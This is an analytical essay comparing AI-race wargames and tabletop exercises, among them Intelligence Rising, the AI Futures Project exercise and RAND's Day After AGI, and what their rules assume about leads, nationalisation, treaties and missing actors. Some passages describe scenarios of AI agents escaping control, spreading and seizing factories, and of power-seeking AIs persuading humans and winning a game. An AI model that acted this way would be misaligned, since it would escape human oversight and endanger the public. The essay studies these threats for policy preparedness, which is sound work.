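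A benchmark lead also differs from the leads that decide these games. In *AI 2027*, the lead that matters is in how fast a company can build its next system, which depends heavily on compute. The American advantage in compute looks much larger than its lead on benchmarks. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. If Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation, as Anthropic says, the gap depends partly on how quickly they can copy what American labs release, and it might grow much wider if the leader stopped releasing its best models. But JPMorganChase warns that the idea that China can only imitate has already given some American policymakers and companies a false sense of security.

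The side with the better model also does not always make more use of AI. JPMorganChase describes an American bet on the most advanced systems and a Chinese bet on spreading cheaper, good-enough ones through the economy. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, including in its security services. Intelligence Rising allows a team that is second in AI to still win through cyber or military power, or at least to prevent anyone else from winning.

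Even if a seven-month lead could be measured perfectly, its value would differ from game to game. In Intelligence Rising it is less than half a turn, so it could easily end in a tie. In the AI Futures Project's exercise it lasts several rounds, during which AI is speeding up research. If the first lab to automate its research had seven months to itself at 25 times the normal pace, it would gain more than 14 years of ordinary progress. If automation only doubled the pace, the lab would gain 14 months of progress, and a rival with enough compute might still catch up.

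## What happens when governments enter the race?

The leading company's government usually wants a say in how the company uses its lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw three kinds of race in games of Intelligence Rising, depending on how players settled this. Sometimes the companies raced with little government interference. In most games, states raced through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming public-private partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the United States and China raced each other directly. They often had to nationalise a company first, because the companies were so far ahead of governments in research.

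When a US government team left its companies alone, the decision often followed party lines, so the next election could reverse it. Chinese government teams seldom stayed out. If neither government did much, American companies usually had the best chance of reaching RTAI first, but they often failed to deal with safety. China sometimes responded by entering the race late and with force, most often when only two American companies were left in contention and were neglecting safety to beat each other. The Chinese players then faced a danger from two foreign companies that the American government had chosen not to control.

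### Why Chinese teams merged and American teams bargained

Facilitators present the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu as separate teams, but the players spent most of their turns around the same table, planning their actions together without being told to. The American government team spent its early turns trying to talk its companies into a joint strategy, and the companies often wanted favourable regulation in return. They were able to bargain because their research capacity and spare cash grew to match or exceed what the government could put into AI. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

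Autonomous weapons often caused friction. The American government team would ask a company to develop them, and the company's players would argue among themselves and sometimes refuse. In quite a few games, companies agreed in exchange for resources or friendlier policy, and many then did the work in secret.

Chinese and American companies can win in the same ways, so the scoring doesn't explain this difference. The rules on nationalisation probably explain part of it. An American company that refuses its government can turn to Congress and the courts, but a Chinese company can expect a takeover if it refuses, so it loses little by cooperating from the start. The players' own ideas about China, which most of them had formed in Europe or North America, presumably explain the rest.

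Midway through a game, players often set up joint organisations, such as an American industry body for AI safety. Towards the end, China often nationalised its company, and the American government formed a partnership or bought a majority stake in, for example, Microsoft's AI division. The American government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national security. By then, the companies seemed to have enough money and soft power to avoid it.

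In many of the American partnerships, the state provided military protection while the company kept the final say over the most important decision, whether to deploy RTAI. Since players portrayed companies as less responsible than either government, this arrangement protected the least careful team without restraining it. In China, the decision effectively belonged to the state, and that arrangement held up better when a crisis hit late in the game.

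Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially alongside an international agreement, solves the coordination problem best. They recommend that governments prepare for it early, with safeguards, rather than improvise it in a crisis. But a nationalised company is only as careful as the government that owns it. Chinese government players usually cared about safety. If they had been reckless, nationalisation would have removed the last people able to object. Facilitators also differed in how they resolved attempts at nationalisation, so its success depended partly on who ran the game.

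In 2026, the US government took considerable control over Anthropic's models without owning any of the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could later affect other labs, and that the dispute led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Brookings (2026) reports that the administration had told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the 43 games, governments that wanted control mostly sought partnerships or ownership. Export controls of this kind aren't among the games' recurring patterns, although they can give a real government a veto over who uses a model much more easily than partnerships or ownership can.

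### Why policy came late

Government teams mostly reacted to problems that AI products had already caused. Even when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or working on RTAI, some government players still focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody had dealt with these problems or because the United States and China had acted against each other. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero, which at that pace would take another two or three turns, about when most sessions end.

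The rules make it hard for governments to keep up with companies. A company's research capacity grows during the game, but a government gets two policy actions per turn throughout. To use invented numbers, suppose each concern takes one action to resolve, and companies create two concerns per turn early on and six later. The two governments' four combined actions per turn are enough at first but too few later, even if neither government uses any on elections or Taiwan. The designers deliberately built this lag into the game, so it is weak evidence about real governments.

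Players rarely broke the cycle by regulating early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the players' policies unimaginative and short-sighted. Government players seldom considered how an early decision would limit their choices once RTAI was near, and even their forward-looking policies were often too weak for the speed of progress. Many of these players worked in AI governance or were training to. If they couldn't think of good regulation in a four-hour game, a minister with less background might not manage it in a real crisis either, although the minister would have staff and more than a few minutes per decision.

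American policy in 2026 was reactive too, but it changed faster than the game allows. In May, President Trump backed off an executive order on AI after technology billionaires lobbied against it. Fortune (2026) described what remained as a kind of ad hoc licensing process for a single model, Anthropic's Mythos. The export controls followed within about a month. Both decisions would easily fit within one two-year turn of Intelligence Rising. Turns that long make governments look slower to act, and to change their minds, than they can be.

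### Elections and Taiwan

American government teams focused heavily on elections. In the turn before a presidential election, some used their actions only to keep the president or the president's party in power. Elections come every two turns, so a team that always does this uses half of its policy actions for campaigning. AI was the deciding factor in few of these elections, and only near the end of a game.

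According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive because other teams could no longer rely on American agreements, and games with this change tended to end badly. But the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching from one party's president to the other's. A Democrat was also the real president for most of the period when the games were played, so a game that started from the present would usually begin with a Democrat in office, and its first change of party would bring in a Republican. This makes it hard to tell whether the party mattered or whether any change of government would have done similar damage.

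Chinese government teams faced no elections, and the facilitators found them more consistent and predictable. The rules make the other side less reliable by giving only that side elections. Real Chinese policy can also change abruptly, but the game has no dice roll for that.

Military force rarely played a big part before the endgame. When it did, the conflict was usually over Taiwan or involved a naval blockade of China. In a typical case, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed research at the American companies. The United States responded and the two sides contained the fighting, but global stability still fell. Taiwan was important in these games but usually didn't decide the outcome. Seizing Taiwan's chip factories could help China more than a blockade if China could restart production.

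The real setback for American companies might be larger than in the game. The facilitators had assumed that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have a factory running in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. When they wrote up the results, they expected it to start running in 2028, with much less capacity than the factories in Taiwan.

In the games, building up military power was often less destabilising than building up cyber power. Players can see an army grow, but they may learn about a cyber programme only when a rival uses it against them. Attacks by the runner-up became more likely near the end, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

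Other exercises focus on Taiwan and treat AI as a weapon. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

### Agreements and defection

Races often led to negotiations in the endgame, when both states could see that RTAI was close. Under time pressure, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did sign a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting.

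Governments have to prepare for a good agreement when it seems least urgent. A government that wants inspections in the fifth turn has to use policy actions on them in the second or third, while also dealing with disinformation and perhaps an election. Once RTAI is obviously close, it is too late to build an inspection system, and whoever is leading the race has less reason to accept one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good ending comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then signing a treaty with strict verification.

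Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When the facilitator ran the secret defection check, usually at least one party cheated, and it was a team with a lot of research capacity. Losing such a team damaged the agreement most, because a team with little research talent can't get far alone.

Agreements can fail often even when each party usually complies. If four parties each have an independent 80 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is only 41 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each would have to be about 97 percent reliable. If each company merges with its government, only two parties remain, and at 80 percent reliability the chance that both comply is 64 percent. This is one reason nationalisation might help an agreement last. But each merged bloc would also have more to gain from cheating, so its reliability might fall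 below 80 percent.

The check may exaggerate cheating because the facilitator asks players about it directly. A team that had forgotten the treaty, or had never considered breaking it, gets a private invitation to do so. Cheating on the last turn also carries no penalty if it succeeds. But real governments have intelligence agencies and military planners whose job includes considering such options, so they would hardly need prompting.

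Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting, though its full headline added not to count them out either. If RTAI is still some years away, talks at that meeting would come earlier than most of those in the games. But AI would only be on the agenda, and the games suggest that setting up an inspection system takes most of the time.

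### Why guarantees of autonomy became central

The facilitators came to think that states needed both a treaty limiting AI research and a guarantee that whoever built RTAI first would leave the others free to govern themselves. Without that guarantee, a runner-up that expected the leader to impose its values permanently had a reason to attack, even if the leader was careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model is consistent with this, since lower enmity lets a leader take more precautions.

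Over the years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected Western states. They live in the UK and the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they consider losing a race while keeping one's autonomy far better than a global catastrophe. In games that China won, the players representing China had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could.

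This promise would be hard to enforce because the two sides would make it while they were roughly equal, and the winner would have to keep it after becoming much stronger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China, for example, from promising to let Western states build their own RTAI and then changing its mind. They suggest building the commitment into the AI systems themselves and letting other states check that the developers have done so. This would require cooperation on either side's most sensitive national security technology. An inspector who can verify the commitment may also learn enough to help steal the system, so each side would have a good excuse to refuse.

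States would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If the winner won't let other states build RTAI, they may have to use the winner's system. A Chinese system might enforce censorship or monitor citizens, and an American one could impose American preferences. A guarantee of autonomy would do little to satisfy a state that wants territory it does not have. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Russia's annexations, China's position on Taiwan and the conflict between the two Koreas.

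This makes the case for guarantees plausible, but the games don't prove it. Few games had any agreement to slow down, and the facilitators don't report how many games ended well or badly with and without a guarantee. Players also don't actually have to live under the winner. The facilitators repeatedly saw the fear, and they propose a guarantee as a remedy.

### Two games about a pause

Two sessions of the AI Futures Project exercise suggest that an agreement also depends on which country wants it. The first used a scenario called "Plan A", in which American leaders were much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect them to be in reality. These leaders led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

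The second scenario, "Optimal China", made China the worried and competent country instead. Its leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. China could be ahead on safety and put everything into catching up on compute, but it still couldn't get a deal. Even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting China's counterproposal. The AIs, which were good at persuading humans, won easily.

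One player who was in both sessions attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States could probably win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover, so China would agree to almost anything that gave it a share of the future. A cautious China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would beat China in 90 percent of races where humans keep control, and that a pause would remove the risk of losing control. If both countries put that risk at 30 percent, the United States can expect 63 percent of the future from racing and China 7 percent. A deal to pause would give them the other 30 percent to divide, so they could easily find terms that both prefer to racing.

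If the United States believes there is no risk, it expects to get 90 percent of the future by racing. A China worried about the risk would accept any share above 7 percent, so a deal remains possible, but only if China settles for 10 percent or less. If China rejects American dominance and insists on 30 percent, it can get an agreement only if the United States puts the risk above about 22 percent. China might therefore achieve more by convincing Washington of the danger than by improving its offer.

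Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks China could have played more boldly and pushed harder for a deal early on. He agrees that its position was difficult and wants to try the scenario again. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition or more data centres. In Intelligence Rising, a Chinese team has several turns to do both.

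Chance may also have contributed. In "Optimal China", the AIs were randomly assigned goals that led them to seek power within some ethical limits. Different goals might have changed the ending, and one session of each scenario isn't enough to separate the effect of the AIs from that of China's weak position. The bargaining problem doesn't depend on the draw, though, since China failed to win over Brazil or the United States in any case.

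In the same game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip production more important. If a month of Taiwanese production normally adds 3 percent to the world's stock of compute, it adds 6 percent after half the stock is gone. An attack meant to slow the race can therefore make the chip factories more tempting to seize.

### RAND's exercises, where nobody plays the rival

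In RAND's two-hour *Day After AGI* exercises, participants usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council (NSC), the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. They come without preparation and respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn. Note-takers record the questions that participants' decisions depended on, and the capabilities and plans that participants wished they had. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

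*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. Participants first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

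In the first turn, every group tried to work out whether China was behind the attack. If it was, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

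The exercise's most useful finding about rivalry is that two governments may share an interest in stopping a rogue AI and still end up fighting because neither can prove that the other didn't send it. Participants wanted to be able to trace attacks quickly, and they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating infected data centres and protecting military communications. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, and ways to deter China and others from taking advantage of the chaos.

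Every group wanted to shut down the infected machines, but participants doubted that the government could do it, because that would require the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would use to ask for that cooperation. Participants disagreed about whether the public should help by destroying dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment that the country needed for its recovery.

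Fifty people took part in the four runs, and 17 of them were current or former government principals or staff. All 11 participants in the last run came from government, while 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts, mostly junior ones. The wish for quick attribution came up in all four runs, so it probably doesn't depend on one kind of participant, but it does depend on the scenario, which hid the attacker's identity and presented China as a suspect.

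Participants also have no direct contact with other countries in the scenario that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten times and describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. After an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants argued about whether AI had merely made biological weapons easier to develop or had changed the threat completely, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons, which would show them who had joined the race, but the format gives other states no way to explain why they joined or to offer to stop.

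In *Two Moonshots*, RAND's scenario about a Chinese AGI programme, the Americans disagreed about how to handle the rivalry. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Their views also depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants often suggested more investment in AI companies and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving labs access to classified data.

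*Two Moonshots* couldn't test whether China would have accepted an understanding, because the offer goes into the notes rather than to other players. In Intelligence Rising, those players might refuse it, demand more, or accept and secretly cheat. The exercise in *Two Moonshots* is therefore good evidence of what American officials would want to know and do, but not of what would happen if they did it. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* has a similar gap. Senior officials play Cabinet members dealing with criminal misuse of a government-backed model. In the second turn, they lose the leverage they had in the first because an equally capable competing model is available for anyone to download. Its release is scripted, so the officials can't prevent it or bargain with the developer.

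A game can easily have someone play the rival. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a stranded American destroyer sets off a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. One simulated NSC committee was made up of people and another of OpenAI's GPT-4, and institute staff played China for both. RAND leaves out this interaction to keep sessions short and let many groups repeat them. For some questions, that trade-off isn't worth it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The answer depends so much on how China would retaliate that someone would have to play China.

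### What the White House simulation took for granted

Jake Sullivan's 2022 White House exercise covered ways an AI arms race with China could go, from trade wars to armed conflict. Its results remain classified, but Sullivan has revealed one assumption. In *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026), The Verge asked him whether any scenario had let the AI industry's interests win out over the government's. He replied that the scenarios had all presumed American export controls on chips would continue.

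Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gradually persuaded Trump to allow sales to China of the H200, the company's second most powerful chip, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Sullivan said leaving out this possibility was perhaps "a failure of imagination" on his part. He had seen the first Trump administration restrict technology exports and did not expect the second to reverse course.

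The planners had tried hard to anticipate China but assumed their own government's policy would not change. RAND's exercises share some of this weakness, because participants assume that American politics will stay much as it is unless the scenario changes it. Intelligence Rising makes a policy reversal more possible, because lobbying and elections can change American policy during play.

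## Which actors are missing or have little to do?

Most AI race games have no seat for chip makers, even though Jensen Huang's lobbying changed American chip policy. Intelligence Rising has two governments and a few companies. Its designers tried larger casts first, but in their early free-form games, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor govern it barely changed the outcome. A small cast is also easier to run, because the facilitator has to keep track of possible deals between every pair of teams, and four teams form 6 pairs while ten form 45.

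An actor may look unimportant only because the rules give it nothing useful to do. A court has almost none of the talent, money or power that Intelligence Rising counts, yet it can stop a government from taking over a company. If the game doesn't allow that move, designers who watch it will conclude that they can leave courts out. The objection applies less to the early games, which had few written rules and let players attempt anything, but a weak actor could still matter only if the facilitator believed its plan would work.

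The most powerful actors can also change during a race. In the 2020 version of Intelligence Rising, the company roles were executives of Alphabet and Tencent. By 2026, three two-year turns later, the strongest developers include OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had a role. The designers concede that they missed the start-ups. Including only today's most powerful companies is risky in a game that covers ten years or more.

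### Two games with a larger cast

The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame for about 40 players. Teams of three play OpenAI, the US government, investors ("Capital") and "The Public", among others. The game has three rounds and no budgets or scores. Players declare their actions, and a game master decides the outcomes.

The Endgame originally had a European Union team, but its players found little to do. That supports the designers of Intelligence Rising, since no written rule limited what the Europeans could do. In a test session in Berkeley, the three players on the Public team spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then launched some sort of coup against the US government, which the game never resolved. Here, a game designer who took part blamed the format for treating the public like a company or a state. That seems right, because real citizens can vote, strike or block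 a building site, while three players with three turns and no election to vote in have few options between complaining and revolting.

The Warsaw game that Sentient Futures ran for leaders of the animal movement had an even broader range of roles. Players represented governments, frontier labs, meat companies, alternative-protein companies, animal advocates, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, when China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

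Advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap, plentiful chicken. The US government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, which halted its adoption there. Later it revoked the non-profit status of some advocacy groups and foundations. Wherever the risk of war, unemployment or food prices rose, concern about food security outweighed concern about animals. A brief agreement to pause AI development collapsed, and by the last round the United States and China were heading for a world war.

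An earlier run of the animal scenario had ended in much the same way. This is weaker confirmation than an independent game would provide, because the same organisers wrote the scenario and adapted both runs from the AI Futures Project exercise. A fast game also favours actors who can decide alone, even if its rules treat every team equally. A president can sign an order within one round, but campaigners need time to build public pressure, and Sentient Futures found that they didn't have enough.

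A less powerful actor did get its way at least once. The EU used its regulations to keep Golden Wing's chicken out, and China responded by offering birds raised without cages. The EU had something China wanted, whereas the advocates in Africa were asking people to pay more for food.

### Start-ups and open-weight developers

In *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, five of the eight players run AI start-ups that compete for investment and government business. The others play a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official. Nobody plays China, so the game can show how start-ups compete with one another but not how that competition affects a race between states.

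One of the five chief executives runs EagerSource, which supports open-source software. A company like this could disrupt Intelligence Rising by publishing the weights of a frontier model, which would give every other team what it could otherwise get only through research or theft. Many more people could also deploy the model. If 1,000 users each had a 99.9 percent chance of deploying it safely, and their chances were independent, there would be only a 37 percent chance that all of them did so. The chances would not really be independent, because copies of one model share its flaws. But users can also remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

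The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which consists of five written scenarios with two endings each, gives a large part to a fictional open-weight developer called OmniAI. In one ending, OmniAI matches the leading lab's breakthrough after four months and publishes the weights, with protections against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the protections within weeks, and criminals use the uncensored models for a wave of automated hacking. In another scenario, investors urge OmniAI to keep its best models to itself. OmniAI gives in after a disappointing release, and the US government then restricts powerful open-weight models altogether.

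These scenarios are poor evidence that open-weight models are dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations built them from nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone has published a model above a certain size and whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse. It chose to leave out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, which make up 128 of the 512 possible combinations. It did so because it thought cases of misuse would be more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered these futures unlikely.

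By late 2026, American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models was affecting the race, an influence that neither the scenarios nor the games emphasise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report on companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The two Republican committee chairs behind the report call the trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work.

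In Intelligence Rising, a company that releases a product earns budget to hire more talent. A Chinese lab that gives its model away may earn little directly, but it can take customers from American labs, reducing what they can spend on research. The US government can't easily stop this without raising costs for American companies that use the free model. A game can show this conflict only if someone plays those companies. If the only American company in the game is a frontier lab, it will probably welcome a ban on its cheaper rivals.

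### Investors and chip makers

Intelligence Rising gives its companies a budget but no shareholders. The Endgame has an investor team, but its three players share one pool of money. The game designer who played in Berkeley would rather have each investor hold stakes in particular companies and have some say in how those companies are run. An investor in OpenAI might then oppose a pause that an investor in a slower rival would support.

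Investors can also make a pause politically harder for a government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. If a slowdown cut the value of those shares by a quarter and other shares held steady, the whole market would fall by about 10 percent. A president would be reluctant to accept that before an election. In Intelligence Rising, the economy affects the election roll, so the facilitator could represent this pressure, but no player has money at stake that would give them a reason to lobby against the pause.

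Investors could also end a race that governments were unwilling to stop. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slows, the economy weakens and funding for new data centres dries up. Most labs turn from larger models to products, and the United States and China come to see AI as one priority among many. Players of Intelligence Rising are unlikely to reach this future because the game's designers set AI progress to be fast.

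Chip makers appear in the games mostly as factories to blockade or seize. The game designer from the Berkeley session considered adding the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to a new version of The Endgame but thought it would be dull to play, since it would only want to make chips, expand and avoid being attacked. Nvidia would be a more interesting role because it wants to sell to both sides, and Huang showed that it can change an American president's mind. When an American team bans chip exports in Intelligence Rising, no player wants the ban lifted because of lost sales, so the game probably makes export controls look more durable than they are.

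### Europe and other states

Europe had a role in the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" session, and one of the earliest free-form games included a president of the EU. But in most of the games, nobody plays other countries, so the facilitator decides how allies respond.

Allies could matter most through the supply of chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends tighter controls on chip-making equipment from the United States and its allies. The US government can't fully enforce such controls without countries like the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced machines. In the Warsaw game, China responded to stricter American export controls by signing a deal with the EU for chip components. A four-team game can include such a deal only if the facilitator thinks of it or a player asks for it.

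The Centre for Future Generations' "Big AI" scenario has two endings for Europe. In both, the United States restricts large open-weight models. In one, a European company called NimbusAI trains a competitive model on a European computing cluster, and Europe can resist pressure from American companies. In the other, Europe has no good alternative, so American companies can threaten to withdraw their services. The Centre chose both outcomes, but the contrast fits the Intelligence Rising designers' view that an actor needs research capacity to have much influence. It also gives a reason to include Europe from the start, because players make the decisions that help or prevent a competitive European developer before one exists.

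A country without a frontier lab can also contribute expertise. In the scenario "Diplomacy", safety tests reveal hidden risks in an American model, and the UK AI Security Institute helps lead the technical work on shared standards. Britain would have few points in Intelligence Rising, but both blocs might trust its test results more than each other's.

### Courts and the public

A court challenge in Intelligence Rising depends on soft power, so a popular company has a better chance in court than an unpopular one, regardless of the law. Courts also have less effect when turns are long. A judge's six-month suspension of a takeover would hardly affect a two-year turn, but it would last two to six turns in the later version of the AI Futures Project exercise. If the company were close to automating its research, that delay could determine who deploys first.

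That version also has a player for the press and public. The Centre for Future Generations considered public backlash but left it out of its nine core factors, because it expected backlash to work mainly by stopping the growth of AI models or by making a treaty more likely. It also counted public opposition as backlash only if more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to shut down AI progress completely.

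A much smaller backlash could affect a race. The Institute for Progress warns that disruption from AI could lead to badly reasoned policies, and gives a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Such a ban would slow research, but it would also reduce the computing capacity available for everything else. If only one country adopted it, its labs would fall behind foreign rivals. The public could therefore slow one side without making the race safer. Players would find it hard to reach this outcome in a game that represents the public only as a soft power score.

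### Staff and outside evaluators

Most games treat a company as a single team. The later AI Futures Project exercise is an exception because it has a separate safety team. But in the session that Adler recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, one player represented all outside safety researchers, campaigners and evaluators, so they could not disagree with one another.

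In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automating AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing, or "pacing", this work, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

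The statement had the support of company leaders as well as staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped to shape the wording. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies once it was public. The companies' support partly fits the games, in which company teams urged governments to coordinate on safety while continuing to race. But the games give employees of rival companies no way to act together.

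In an earlier letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They accused the US government of using each company's fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is the trust problem from the formal models. With the payoffs in RAND's example, a side should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If talking to a rival's staff raised that confidence from 50 to 70 percent, restraint would become the better choice. Teams in Intelligence Rising can talk before they commit, but each team speaks as a single actor and may be lying.

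Employees can also refuse to work. In the Warsaw game, advocates organised a strike of vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, predicts that more than 99 percent of research tasks will be automated by 2032. If either is right, employees have between two and six years in which a strike could seriously delay research. Their knowledge may stay useful for longer. In *AI 2027*, for example, a whistleblower forces the crucial decision when AI already does most of the research.

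The statement doesn't specify what governments should build. The Institute for Progress finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A lab that crossed one would have incentives to move researchers and compute to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. The institute also wants the US government and companies to develop technology for verifying agreements, including a data centre that outsiders can fully inspect. Government teams in Intelligence Rising could start developing such technology early, but they rarely did, because it would use up scarce policy actions.

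Outside evaluators have begun working inside the labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

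An evaluator could have helped in RAND's *Two Moonshots*, in which an American company claims to have reached AGI. Predd and colleagues found that participants felt they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, but nobody in the exercise could inspect the system. In Intelligence Rising, an embedded evaluator would make it harder for a company to promise safety research while secretly putting its talent into capability. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might eventually help each trust the other. It can't do the same for Washington and Beijing unless Chinese labs accept similar inspections.

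### Who can break a pause?

Open-weight developers are probably the most important omission. A facilitator can represent many of the other missing actors by adjusting the existing teams. Investors make pausing more expensive, for example, and evaluators make cheating easier to detect. But a developer that publishes a frontier model changes how many actors are in the race.

Suppose the closed labs all agree to pause for a year. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If open-weight developers kept going at the same pace, anyone could download a model as capable as the paused ones after four months. For the other eight months, the pause would hold back only the labs that had agreed to it. The open-weight developers might slow down too, since some of them train their models on the outputs of closed ones. But a government that wanted the pause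 to work for the full year would have to bring them into the agreement or limit their access to compute.

The concentration of compute is also the best reason for leaving them out. In the "Optimal China" session, the five largest groups of AI systems controlled roughly 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The public could use frontier AI during part of the game but did not change the outcome much, though one participant thought it could have if there had been a pause. In an all-out race, the largest developers may well decide the result whether or not anyone plays the smaller ones. The omission matters more when players hold back. Intelligence Rising's facilitators found that early pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but in the standard game almost every actor that could break a pause is played by a participant.

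## Which causes are fixed by assumption instead of played out?

Players can change only what the designers leave open. In Intelligence Rising, a team can steal a rival's research or sign a treaty, but it can't discover that AI progress has stalled or that coming second is bearable. The designers decided these things in advance, and their decisions often make a particular ending more likely.

### How fast AI improves

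The designers of Intelligence Rising set AI progress in the game to be faster than they expected in reality, so each government gets only 10 to 14 policy actions in a session of five to seven turns. If radically transformative AI (RTAI) took twice as long to arrive, each would get 20 to 28 and could set up an inspection system without neglecting everything else. Governments act late in the games partly because of this choice.

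The fast pace has held up well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it "surprisingly more accurate" than they had intended. They also think their 2020 technology tree was a reasonable approximation of progress up to 2024, although it did not specifically anticipate ChatGPT. They are assessing their own work, but others also underestimated the pace. In a 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on the capability benchmarks with a 2024 or 2025 deadline.

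A good match up to 2024 is weak evidence of how quickly the last levels of the tree will be reached. That depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research, and the AI Futures Project's exercise assumes it does. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's research runs at about 50 times the normal pace by September 2027.

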